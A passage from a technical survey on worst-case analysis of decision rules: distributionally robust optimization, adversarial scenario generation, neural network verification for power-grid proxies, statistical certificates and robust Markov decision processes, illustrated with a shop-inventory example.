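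For other losses, let ρ be the sharpest upward curvature of the loss. The penalty for moving a record bends the score downward with curvature 1/γ. If γ is below 1/ρ, this outweighs the loss's curvature everywhere, so the score has a single peak that gradient ascent can reliably find. Above 1/ρ there may be several peaks or none. Methods that need a single peak therefore only work for small γ, which usually means small shifts. A record moves by γ times the slope of the loss at its destination, so if that slope never exceeds G, the guarantee covers only shifts smaller than G/ρ. The squared loss is an exception because its slope has no upper limit, so a record can move any distance even with γ just below 1.

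For the shop, the problem is instead that gradient ascent can miss the worst case. A worst case exists for every γ, because the cost rises linearly while the penalty rises with the square of the distance. But the cost has a sharp corner at the margin, and no γ is small enough to smooth it out. With a margin of 20 and γ = 2, gradient ascent from an error of +18 starts on the surplus side and stops at +16, where the score is 3. The highest score is 8, at an error of +26.

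### The double loop

In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) turned the dual form into a training method. An inner loop runs gradient ascent on a record, for 15 steps in their experiments, to find its most damaging version. An outer loop then adjusts the rule slightly to reduce the loss on that version, and the process repeats with another record. Training this way took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

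If the loss is smooth and γ is small enough, the inner loop converges quickly, and the sum of the dual form and δ²/(2γ) bounds the worst expected loss at every radius. This bound applies only to the records. A bound for the distribution they came from also needs a statistical error term, which Sinha and colleagues acknowledge may be too large for security-critical uses.

Most neural networks fail the smoothness condition because they are built from ReLU units, whose output has a corner, as the shop's cost does. Sinha and colleagues proved that finding the worst input for such a network is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. They recommend smooth units instead, but these do not remove the limit on γ. In their main experiment on handwritten digits, the single-peak property held for 98% of the training images. When they doubled γ, it failed for more than 10%, and they describe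 their method as only a heuristic in that range.

Another experiment used a decision rule that pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, for at most 400 steps. During training, the adversary slightly shifted each new position of the pole towards a lower reward. In tests with a pole twice as heavy, the robust rule lasted 334 steps on average and the ordinary rule 150. With gravity five times as strong, they lasted 399 and 190 steps. On the original task and its easier variants, both lasted about 400. The adversary had never altered weight or gravity, so protection against one kind of disturbance carried over to another. The problem is small, however, and the robust rule was compared only with one trained without any disturbance.

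### The adversary as a map

The double loop produces a list of moved records, and each new record needs its own search. Older methods that compute the worst distribution as one large linear program have the same limitation and scale badly. Xu and colleagues note that the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of records, so 5,000 records lead to about 25 million unknowns.

One proposed approach represents the adversary as a transport map T, a function that turns any scenario x into a more damaging version T(x). A neural network assigns a velocity to every point at every moment, and T(x) is where x ends up after following these velocities for a fixed time. The adversary is therefore a flow-based generator, which produces stressed scenarios by sampling ordinary ones and applying T to them.

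A map sends each point to only one place, so it cannot produce the shop's worst distribution, which splits the record at +20 between two places. *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives another example, in which the only worst distribution divides the probability at one data point among several places and leaves the other points where they were. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that P₀ has a density, so that its probability is spread smoothly. Brenier's theorem then guarantees that the optimal transport plan is a map. If the shop's errors were spread smoothly around +20, those above the threshold would move up and those below it would move down.

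The difficulty also arises in practice because real data sets are finite. At a margin of 23.75, a map that moves the whole record at +20 down produces a distribution 2.5 from the original, and one that moves it up produces a distance of 6.1. No γ gives a distance of 5. A designer who has chosen a radius from past periods of stress may be unable to reach it by adjusting γ.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, update the rule and the map together instead of finishing the adversary's search at every step:

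θ ← θ − τ E[∂C/∂θ at (θ, T(x))]

T(x) ← T(x) + η [∂C/∂v at (θ, T(x)) − (T(x) − x)/γ].

Here τ and η are step lengths. The first line changes the rule to lower its average loss on the stressed records. The second line moves each stressed record towards a higher loss, while its last term pulls the record back towards its starting point. In the squared-loss example, with θ held at 0 and η = 0.2, the record moves from 1 to 1.2, then 1.36, and so on towards 2. The double loop would complete these steps before changing θ, whereas the single loop changes θ at every step.

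These updates apply only to the training records. A neural network is therefore trained at the same time to predict each record's current stressed version, by minimising the average squared distance between its output and that version. It can then produce a stressed version of new circumstances without another search. The convergence theorem does not cover the network, which may copy the adversary imperfectly.

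One safeguard is to use the map's output only as the starting point for a record-by-record search, which can then correct some of the network's errors. Zhu and Xie (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Iterative Algorithms in Continuous Probability Spaces*, found that learned maps gave good starting points for such a search on features of CIFAR-10 photographs and reduced the computation it needed.

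### What the convergence theorem promises

Cheng, Xie and colleagues proved that their method reaches an ε-stationary point in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². The slopes there are at most about ε, so small changes to the rule or the map make little difference. Making ε ten times smaller can take a hundred times as many steps.

The theorem assumes a smooth loss and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. For each record, the condition requires

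½ ‖slope‖² ≥ μ × (highest possible score − current score)

for some positive μ. The slope can then vanish only at the highest peak, so the map ends up close to the true worst response to the final rule. But the condition assumes away false peaks like the one at 16 in the shop. Where it fails, the ascent may stop at a false peak, and the distribution it returns will make the rule look safer than it is.

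The guarantee for the rule is weaker, even when the condition holds. Small changes cannot improve a stationary rule much, but a very different rule might have a far lower worst-case loss. Cheng and colleagues also analyse the reverse order, in which the adversary commits first. They note that the two problems may have different solutions but share their stationary points, so reaching a stationary point does not show which problem the method has solved.

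The ability to handle large γ is presented as a main advantage over the double loop. The theorem allows any γ as long as its condition holds, but the squared loss violates that condition for γ ≥ 1. Large values are useful for losses that rise more slowly than the perturbation penalty, though the analyst still has to guard against local maxima that are not global.

### Tests on images, funds and power cuts

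The first experiment was a regression problem with 200 artificial two-dimensional records. At γ = 0.5, both loops reached the same solution, but the single loop needed 751 evaluations of the adversary's gradient and the double loop needed 1,078. The 30% reduction is modest because the double loop started each inner search from its previous answer and soon averaged about one evaluation per record. The single loop also needed fewer evaluations at γ = 1. The double loop worked at both settings, so the comparison measures speed and does not test the claim about larger shifts.

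The other experiments used 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. A variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list, first reduced each digit to 32 numbers and each photograph to 256. The adversary changed these numbers instead of the pixels, because distances between the lists reflect what an image shows better than distances between pixels do. The slopes shrank steadily during training, and the network produced recognisable changes in test images it had not been trained on.

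Some of the stressed digits began to look like a different digit. This makes them awkward to train on, because the loss is still computed with the original label. The equivalent in operations would be a scenario that could not occur.

None of these experiments involves an operational system. The tutorial on generative models that Cheng and colleagues published in 2026 comes closer, with examples from finance and electricity. The finance example divides money among six exchange-traded funds. A generator learned the pattern of daily returns from 2023 and 2024. An adversary then shifted the generated returns while the portfolio adapted, with γ set to 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10. On returns from 2025, the portfolio trained with γ = 0.1 ended with the most wealth.

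This is weak evidence for the method, because it covers a single year and the best γ could be identified only from the test results. The stress test lowered every fund's return by 0.1 percentage points a day. Since each portfolio is fully invested, every portfolio's return fell by the same amount, so the test cannot distinguish a robust portfolio from a fragile one.

The adversary's changes are also simple enough to work out by hand. Each return moves by γ times the slope of the loss, and that slope is proportional to the share of money in the fund. The return on a fund holding half the money therefore falls five times as far as the return on one holding a tenth, which pushes the portfolio towards an even split. The tutorial does not report results for an equal split among the six funds, which would have been a natural comparison.

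For electricity, the tutorial trained a generator on 245,472 records of power cuts in ten counties around Atlanta, taken every 15 minutes from 2018 to 2024. The generator reproduced each county's patterns and the main correlations between counties reasonably well. The example has no adversary and no decision, such as where to station repair crews. It also treats the records as independent, so it cannot represent how a storm develops. The example shows that a generator can supply a nominal distribution for such a system, which is only the starting point for a stress test.

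The tutorial mentions inventory only as a textbook example, and this work uses medical prediction as motivation but does not test it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest guarantees apply to idealised distributions and maps, which differ substantially from neural networks trained on finite data.

### Changing frequencies instead of scenarios

Divergence sets lead to a much simpler calculation. If the adversary pays τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of a price for distance, the worst probabilities are

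pᵢ proportional to p₀ᵢ exp(Cᵢ/τ),

where Cᵢ is the loss on record i. The analyst computes the loss on each record once, and the formula gives the new frequencies. It needs no slopes, so it works for a rule that orders whole cartons or a simulator that returns only a cost, where gradient ascent gets stuck.

At a margin of 20, the shop's three records cost 40, 20 and 0. With τ = 18.2, each extra 20 of cost triples a record's weight, so the weights are 9, 3 and 1. The table compares this adversary with one that moves the records within the order-2 ball of radius 5.

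| Record | Moving the records | Changing their frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | Moves to −22 | Share rises from 33% to 69% |
| 0 | Moves to −2 | Share falls from 33% to 23% |
| +20 | Moves to +28 | Share falls from 33% to 8% |
| Average cost | 32.2 | 32.3 |

The two adversaries do almost the same damage but call for opposite responses. One moves records, which creates a larger surge than any in the data, and the best defence is to raise the margin to 23.75. The other changes frequencies, which makes slow days more common, and the best margin against a divergence set of the corresponding size is about 14.5.

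The difference between the two adversaries matters most when several things can go wrong together. Suppose ten shops share one warehouse and the records contain no day on which all ten were busy. Reweighting the records cannot produce such a day, but moving them can. Once the warehouse runs short, an extra customer adds the same loss in any shop, so with γ = 2 the adversary that moves records raises all ten errors by 8, a total of 80. Raising a single shop's error by 80 would incur ten times the penalty.

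The surge across all ten shops comes from the slope of the cost and the way distance is measured, not from any evidence that it could happen. Dai and colleagues argue that when data are scarce, a generator needs to represent the ambiguity set in a structured, controllable way, and that matching the true process is secondary. That is reasonable when the designer is looking for weaknesses to investigate, but harder to defend when the designer uses the scenarios to set stock levels, because the company pays for the extra stock even if the surge is unrealistic.

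Reweighting can cover events missing from the records if the designer first replaces the records with a smooth distribution. A bell curve with the shop's mean and variance gives errors above +40 on about 0.7% of days, and the adversary can then make them common. The designer can also add scenarios by hand or take them from a transport map, then use reweighting to set their probabilities. Either way, the designer has to assume a starting frequency for each new event, because the records contain no occurrences to count.

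## Can it be proved that nothing worse exists?

A search for bad inputs gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Verification computes an upper bound on a rule's loss, or on how far the rule can exceed a limit, and this bound holds for every input in the uncertainty set. If the two bounds are equal, their shared value is the worst case.

The shop needs only two calculations for this, one at each end of the range, but checking the ends is not generally enough for a neural network. Most work on verification concerns networks built from ReLU units. Each unit computes ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The rest of the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so the hard part is tracking which units receive positive inputs.

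### An exact encoding

Suppose a unit's input z can range from l to u. If l and u have the same sign, the unit is always on or always off, and its output is a linear function of z. If l is negative and u is positive, the analyst adds a variable b that must equal 0 or 1, and describes the output a by four inequalities:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·b, a ≤ z − l(1 − b).

With b = 1, the inequalities force a = z, which is possible only if z is at least 0. With b = 0, they force a = 0, which is possible only if z is at most 0, so they reproduce the unit exactly. Writing every unit this way gives a mixed-integer linear program, which has linear conditions and requires some variables to be whole numbers. A standard solver can then look for the most damaging input and prove that no other input does more damage.

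The proof can take a very long time. Fifty undecided units have 2⁵⁰ on-off patterns, about 10¹⁵, although solvers rule out most of them in bulk. Tighter limits l and u help because they leave fewer units undecided at the start.

*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) applied the encoding to networks that predict generator settings for a power grid. On test data, the predictions were off by less than 1% of the generators' limits on average. The exact worst-case errors were up to 100 times the test averages. The solver ran until the largest error it had found equaled the upper bound it had proved, so this difference does not come from loose bounds.

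Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, asked the same question about cost. Their networks solve DC-OPF, the linear version of the dispatch problem. After each prediction, a repair step brings every generator within its limits and shifts the outputs until supply equals demand. Chen and colleagues encoded the repair step along with the network and searched for the largest regret, the extra cost compared with the optimal dispatch. All loads could rise or fall together by a given percentage, and each could deviate by a further 5% of its nominal value.

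| Grid | Common change in load | Worst regret found by gradient search | Worst regret found by solver | Proved ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 nodes | ±20% | $6,049 | $69,109 | $69,109 |
| 300 nodes | ±5% | $572,166 | $651,164 | $651,164 |
| 300 nodes | ±20% | $572,166 | $582,808 | $9.3 million |
| 1,354 nodes | ±20% | $571,253 | $578,732 | $236 million |

On the 118-node grid, the solver finished in a minute. It showed that the true worst case was more than ten times as large as the one the gradient search had found, so anyone who relied on the search alone would have badly misjudged that network.

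The solver was also less reliable on larger problems. The 20% load range includes the whole 5% range, so the worst regret on the 300-node grid must be at least $651,164 in the third row too. Yet after six hours the solver had found only $582,808. On the largest grid, the proven ceiling is about 400 times the worst regret found, so it is valid but of very little use to an operator.

### Bounding with straight lines

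A cheaper approach gives up exactness and computes a ceiling or floor that is certainly valid but possibly loose. Take the small function

y = ReLU(x) − 0.5x, with x between −1 and 1.

For x between −1 and 1, the true range of y = ReLU(x) − 0.5x is 0 to 0.5. The crudest method bounds each term separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and −0.5x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so y lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The lower bound of −0.5 is too low because reaching it would require x to be 1 in one term and negative or zero in the other.

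Linear bound propagation avoids this by keeping x in the formula. On this range, ReLU(x) never falls below the line αx, for any slope α from 0 to 1, and never rises above the line (x + 1)/2. Substituting these lines gives

(α − 0.5)x ≤ y ≤ 0.5.

The upper bound is already exact, but the lower bound depends on the slope α. With α = 0 or α = 1, the lower bound is −0.5, no better than before. With α = 0.5, x cancels and the lower bound is 0, the true minimum.

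CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, does the same for whole networks. It works backwards from the output to the input, replacing each undecided unit with a line. To find a floor, it uses a line below the unit if raising the unit's value would raise the output, and a line above it if that would lower the output. The result is a linear function of the inputs that is never higher than the network's output. Its minimum over a box can be computed in one pass by setting each input to whichever end of its range lowers the total.

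CROWN sets its slopes by a fixed rule. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts them by gradient steps to tighten the bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the analyst can stop at any time without losing the guarantee.

Even the best slopes can leave a gap. Suppose a rule passes on a requested order x but cuts it off at 0 and 0.5:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1.

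This order is never negative, but α-CROWN could not prove it and would return "unknown". The upper bounding line for the subtracted unit is 0.25(x + 1), so the proved lower bound on the order is (α − 0.25)x − 0.25. No choice of the slope α raises the minimum of this bound above −0.25.

Branch-and-bound settles the question by splitting the range at x = 0. In the lower half, both units are off and y is 0. In the upper half, ReLU(x) is x and the line above the subtracted unit tightens to 0.5x, so y is at least 0.5x and cannot be negative. One split was enough here, but a verifier may need to split many units, and each split can double the number of cases. With unlimited time, the method ends in a proof or a counterexample, but in practice it often runs out of time first.

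β-CROWN builds these splits into the bound computation, and GenBaB extends them to curved functions such as the squares and products in power-flow equations. Together they form the tool α,β-CROWN, which took first place among 13 tools in the latest annual competition, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points and a wrong answer cost 150. The runner-up, Vibecheck, came from two researchers who had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write it over two months.

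Parameter counts give a poor idea of what verifiers can handle. The smallest tasks for the competition's largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, change a single pixel. For vision transformers, which have a more complicated design, the benchmark proposed by the α,β-CROWN team uses networks of only two or three layers and lets each colour value change by at most 1 part in 255. Operational questions tend to involve much wider input ranges, such as every load on a power grid moving by tens of percent.

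### Power-flow networks under proof

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) studied a set that wide in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*. AC optimal power flow is the dispatch problem with the full nonlinear equations of alternating current. Their grids had 57, 118, 300 and 793 nodes, and loads ranged from 60% to 100% of their nominal values. For each grid they drew 55,000 demand scenarios, using 40,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing.

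One design, a "power" network, predicts the output and voltage of each generator, and a conventional program then works out the state of the rest of the grid. The other, a "voltage" network, predicts the voltage at every node, and fixed formulas then give all power flows. The voltage networks were about 7,000 to 60,000 times as fast as solving the problem conventionally, and the power networks were 40 to 140 times as fast.

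Giraud and colleagues trained each design twice, once normally and once with a penalty on the worst case. The penalty is CROWN's upper bound on how far the network can violate each limit anywhere in the load range, averaged over the grid's components. This bound changes smoothly enough with the network's weights that gradient descent can reduce it during training. For the voltage networks, the penalty first covered voltages and currents. The researchers added generator limits later, once tighter voltage bounds had also tightened the bounds on power.

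After training, they used the full α,β-CROWN to certify each network. Each run of the tool gives only a yes-or-no result, such as whether a violation can exceed 2 units, so they ran it repeatedly, each time halving the range that could contain the worst violation. When a run timed out, they kept the last upper bound proved. The table shows violations of the generators' limits on active power, the power that does useful work. One unit is 100 megawatts, the usual base for these test grids.

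| Grid and design | Largest in 5,000 tests, ordinary | Largest in 5,000 tests, penalised | Certified ceiling, ordinary | Certified ceiling, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 nodes, power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.37 | 1.31 |
| 57 nodes, voltage | 0.10 | 0.30 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
| 118 nodes, power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.06 | 1.14 |
| 118 nodes, voltage | 1.21 | 1.48 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
| 300 nodes, power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.73 | 16.50 |
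| 300 nodes, voltage | 3.80 | 3.70 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 793 nodes, power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 38.86 | 4.11 |
| 793 nodes, voltage | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

The penalty lowered every ceiling, by about 45% to 89% for the power networks and by at least 90% for the voltage networks. The paper's text gives a minimum of 55% for the power networks, which doesn't match its own figures.

The penalty certainly made the networks easier to verify, but how much safer it made them is unknown. The true worst case lies somewhere between the test maximum and the ceiling. For the ordinary 793-node voltage network, it might be 3,000 or 1. The test maxima hardly changed, and several rose. The ceiling of 3,820 units is 382,000 megawatts, on a grid whose entire nominal load is 13,218 megawatts. Giraud and colleagues attribute ceilings like this mainly to loose bounds and time limits of 100 to 300 seconds.

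An operator can still use the lower limit, because a rule with a proved limit of 4.66 is easier to plan around than one with a proved limit of 3,820, whatever their true worst cases are.

The voltage networks also allowed proofs about the rest of the grid. The penalty cut the ceiling on line-flow violations from 10.96 to zero on the 57-node grid, and left ceilings of 0.61, 0.71 and 2.12 on the larger ones. The ceilings on voltage violations fell to between 0.13 and 0.38 of the nominal voltage. Grid operators usually keep voltages within 5% or 10% of nominal, so the ceiling of 0.35 on the 793-node grid does not prove that grid safe. Giraud and colleagues accept that this ceiling may have to be lowered before deployment. For reactive power, which supports voltage but does no useful work, the remaining ceilings were between 2.53 and 9.22 units.

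No such proof exists for line flows under the power networks, because the program that computes them loops until it converges and has no fixed formula to bound. Yet some of these networks' largest violations in the tests were in line flows. On the 300-node grid, the largest line-flow violation was 1.20 with ordinary training and 1.77 with the penalty.

Giraud and colleagues then narrowed the load range from both ends towards 80%. Almost all the certified violations disappeared for the power networks, but large ones persisted for the voltage networks even when the range was tiny. A network's output can hardly vary over such a small range, so most of the remaining violation is probably due to the difficulty of bounding the nonlinear formulas.

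They suggest clamping generator settings to their limits after the prediction, which would remove the violations in the table. But clamping changes how much power the grid receives, so other generators have to make up the difference. Chen and colleagues' repair step makes this adjustment, and their encoding includes that step. The ceilings for the AC networks apply to the predictions before any such correction.

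### Certifying each answer as it comes

A network's average performance gives little warning of its worst case. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, cite Chen and colleagues as finding that dispatch networks with average gaps under 1% can have worst-case gaps above 100%. They consider verification before deployment too computationally demanding, and too pessimistic a test of whether to adopt a network. They propose instead to check every answer when the network gives it.

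The check uses linear programming duality. Suppose demand is 100 units. One generator can supply up to 80 at a cost of 10 each, and another can supply the rest at 30 each, so the cheapest plan costs 800 + 600 = 1,400. One network outputs a plan of 79 and 21 units, which costs 1,420. A second network outputs a price of 29 per unit, at which buyers would pay 2,900. The cheap generator could then make at most 80 × 19 = 1,520 in profit, and the expensive one would lose money on every unit, so total profit is at most 1,520. Production cost equals what buyers pay minus the generators' profit, so no plan can cost less than 2,900 − 1,520 = 1,380.

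The proposed plan is therefore at most 40 above the optimum, or 2.9% of 1,380, and finding this limit did not require solving the problem. The true excess is 20, or 1.4%. The certificate is still valid if the price is badly chosen, though it is looser.

In Klamkin and colleagues' hybrid solver, the operator sets a tolerance. If the certified gap is within that tolerance, the system uses the network's answer, and otherwise it calls a conventional solver. In the example, a tolerance of 2% would trigger the solver even though the plan was good enough. Klamkin and colleagues tested the method on 240,000 dispatch problems for each of three grids based on the European transmission system. The table shows how many times faster the hybrid solver was than the conventional one, with networks trained for a tolerance of 1%.

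| Grid | Tolerance 0.5% | Tolerance 1% | Tolerance 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 nodes | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 2,869 nodes | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 nodes | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

The drop at 0.5% comes partly from the training target. At that tolerance, networks trained to reduce the gap everywhere were 168 times as fast as the solver on the smallest grid, though they were slower than the other networks at 1%.

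These figures exclude training time. On the largest grid, training took 70 minutes, while the conventional solver needed about 12 minutes for the whole batch, assuming, as the study does, that the work divides perfectly among 24 processors. The network therefore saves time only if there are at least six such batches to run.

The hybrid solver guarantees the cost of each answer but not its speed. On an unusual day, most cases might fail the check and go to the solver, and the operator would then wait as long as before. This delay is much better than an expensive dispatch if there is time to wait, as in planning studies, but worse if the answer must arrive within seconds. The certificate also applies only to the loads the system received, so if a faulty meter reports the wrong load, the operator gets a solution certified for that load rather than the real one.

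### Certificates from sampled scenarios

Statistical certificates work without a formula for the rule or a set of allowed inputs. Suppose the shop sets its margin equal to the largest error in 1,000 days of records, and let q be the error that is exceeded on 0.3% of days. The margin is below q only if all 1,000 recorded errors are, which has a probability of 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if future days resemble past ones, the shop can be 95% confident that it will run short on at most 0.3% of them, whatever the distribution of errors.

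This limits how often the rule fails but not how badly, so on one of the remaining days the shop could be short by 1 unit or by 10,000.

A single record determined the shop's margin. More complicated rules depend on more records, which weakens the certificate. In Campi and colleagues' version, the designer computes a statistic called complexity, roughly the number of records that shape the predictor or that it fails to cover, and uses it to calculate upper and lower bounds on the probability of failure. The certificate applies to the whole region of disturbances around each record, even if training used only a few sample points from that region.

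The same reasoning applies to the power-flow tests, where the power networks violated no generator's active-power limit by a visible amount in 5,000 cases. With 95% confidence, they would do so in fewer than 0.06% of cases drawn the same way. The proof for the ordinary 793-node network allows violations of up to 38.86 units, which is compatible with the test result. If loads keep following the test distribution and a rare violation is tolerable, the 0.06% bound is more informative. If an attacker can pick the loads, that bound does not apply, but the 38.86-unit ceiling still holds.

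Some tools in the verification competition do not always give a proof. Two switch to statistical methods when a network is too large for their exact ones, and these methods give only probabilistic guarantees, according to Ladner and colleagues' report. Another, SobolBox, reports that a property holds if a search of sampled points finds no violation. Its developer describes this approach as high-confidence but unsound.

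### What a proof leaves out

A proof concerns a mathematical function, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after each step. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. According to *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking neural network computations, proofs about real numbers can certify networks that fail in floating-point execution. Some software forces identical results everywhere, but it is slower and takes considerable engineering.

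Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a correct bound on the ideal network need not hold for the deployed one. They also found that none of the several leading verifiers they tested was sound in practice. They designed their test networks to behave differently under different arithmetic, so the result doesn't show that ordinary networks often violate their proven bounds. If an operator trained the network in-house, rounding probably matters only when the proof holds by a very small margin. But an untrusted supplier can make the difference between the ideal and deployed networks as large as it wants, so even a wide margin is no protection. Szász and colleagues think a practical verifier will have to assume a particular deployment, with a known precision and a fixed order of operations, and model it exactly.

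Rounding also complicates counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside their limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as right. Since 2026 the input must satisfy its limits exactly. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

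The physical model is a more ordinary source of error. A voltage network's predictions imply a load at every node that differs from the load customers actually draw. For the penalised 793-node network, the implied active loads matched the real ones to 98.7% over the whole grid but only to 84.9% at individual nodes, where the penalty had made the match worse. The certified line flows are those of the grid state that the network predicted. With the real loads, the grid would settle into a different state, and some lines could carry more than their certified maximum. Some lines are extremely sensitive to voltage errors. Giraud and colleagues describe one for which a voltage error of 0.01 becomes a current error of about 50 units.

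A simplified physical model can still yield a guarantee if the analyst knows whether it overstates or understates the harm. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) examines networks that decide which power lines to switch off when there is a risk of wildfire. It searches for the conditions in which those decisions would leave the most demand unserved, even after operators have adjusted the generators as well as possible. The simplified equations allow some adjustments that are physically impossible, so the calculated shortfall is never larger than the real one, and the true worst case is at least as bad as the one reported. This result can justify rejecting a network, but approving one would require equations that never understate the shortfall and a search that covers every input.

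Finally, the ceiling applies only to inputs in the set. Giraud and colleagues certified loads from 60% to 100% of nominal, so a heatwave that pushes one city to 105% falls outside their set. The set is also wider than necessary. Loads in the training data tended to rise and fall together, but the proof covers every combination, including one town at 60% while its neighbour is at 100%. Some of the remaining violations may occur only in combinations that no real day would produce. Chen and colleagues' set, in which each load stays close to a common level, excludes most of these. With either set, an operator can instantly check whether the current loads lie inside it and use a conventional solver if they do not.

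## What changes when decisions follow one another?

Each action changes the circumstances of the next decision, so a proved limit on each decision does not limit the combined effect of a series. The shop starts Tuesday with surplus stock if it ordered too much on Monday, or with a backlog if it ordered too little and the unserved customers agreed to wait.

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system is in a state s, such as a stock level. The policy observes the state and picks an action a. The system then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and yields a reward R(s, a, s′), which is a loss with its sign reversed. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The goal is to maximise the expected value of

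r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100.

Let V(s) be the highest expected total from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summed over s′.

The best action therefore balances the immediate reward against the value of the state it leads to. A computer can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge.

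*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses an example with three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving leads from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. The policy earns a reward of 1 for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The best policy moves in state 1 and stays in the other two, which earns 100 from any starting state.

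Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal from every starting state and needs neither memory nor randomness. With an adversary, such a policy may not exist.

### False reports and altered responses

Zhang and colleagues introduced the state-adversarial MDP, in which the adversary falsifies what the policy observes. When the true state is s, the adversary may report any state ŝ in a set B(s), usually the states close to s. The policy chooses its action based on ŝ, but the system transitions from s. For example, a GPS error can make a car turn in the wrong place without changing where the car is when it starts the turn.

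In a robust MDP, the policy observes the true state and the adversary chooses the transition probabilities from an uncertainty set. This model suits changes in the world itself, such as a heavier load or a more slippery road. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) mentions researchers who used robust MDPs to compare the worst-case costs of two screening guidelines for colorectal cancer. In the shop example, the state-adversarial model fits a faulty stock counter, and a robust MDP fits a supplier whose trucks start breaking down.

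Robust MDPs with general uncertainty sets are NP-hard to solve, even when the sets are convex, as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes. Much of the research therefore assumes (s, a)-rectangular sets. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains that these let the adversary pick the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. The Bellman equation then needs only one change:

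V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Repeated substitution still solves the problem, and the best policy again needs no memory or randomness. But the policy is too cautious, because the adversary can make the same truck run reliably on quiet days and break down on every busy one, even if no real fault behaves like that.

A less cautious version, the s-rectangular set, can link the probabilities of different actions in the same state. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, a shop has two suppliers that share one truck. The truck serves the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, and the adversary picks p. If the shop always uses the same supplier, the adversary can ensure that no delivery comes. If the shop flips a coin each morning to choose a supplier, it gets a delivery half the time, whatever p is. The coin would not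 help if the adversary could set each supplier's probability separately, because then both could fail. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) confirms that randomising can improve the worst case for s-rectangular sets but not for (s, a)-rectangular ones.

### When a smooth response helps

A false report does harm only if it changes what the policy does. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a bound. Let D be the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that an allowed false report can cause. The adversary can then lower the policy's value by at most

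2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R_max × D,

where R_max is the largest possible reward in one step. If D is zero, the adversary has no power at all. In the three-state example, a policy that flips a coin between staying and moving earns 50 whatever the reports are. The policy that earned 100 now earns nothing if the adversary may report any state: it reports state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 otherwise, so every action is wrong.

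The bound is a very weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, it equals 19,802 × D. No policy in the example can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only when a false report changes the action probabilities by less than about 0.5%. The bound is more useful as a guide to training, where designers can penalise large values of D.

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, derived a related bound from a neural network's weights. The bound is proportional to the size of the allowed error and to a limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input. Deleting connections never raises this limit, so it never weakens the bound. But a network with no connections left has a perfect bound only because it ignores its input, which also makes it useless as a policy.

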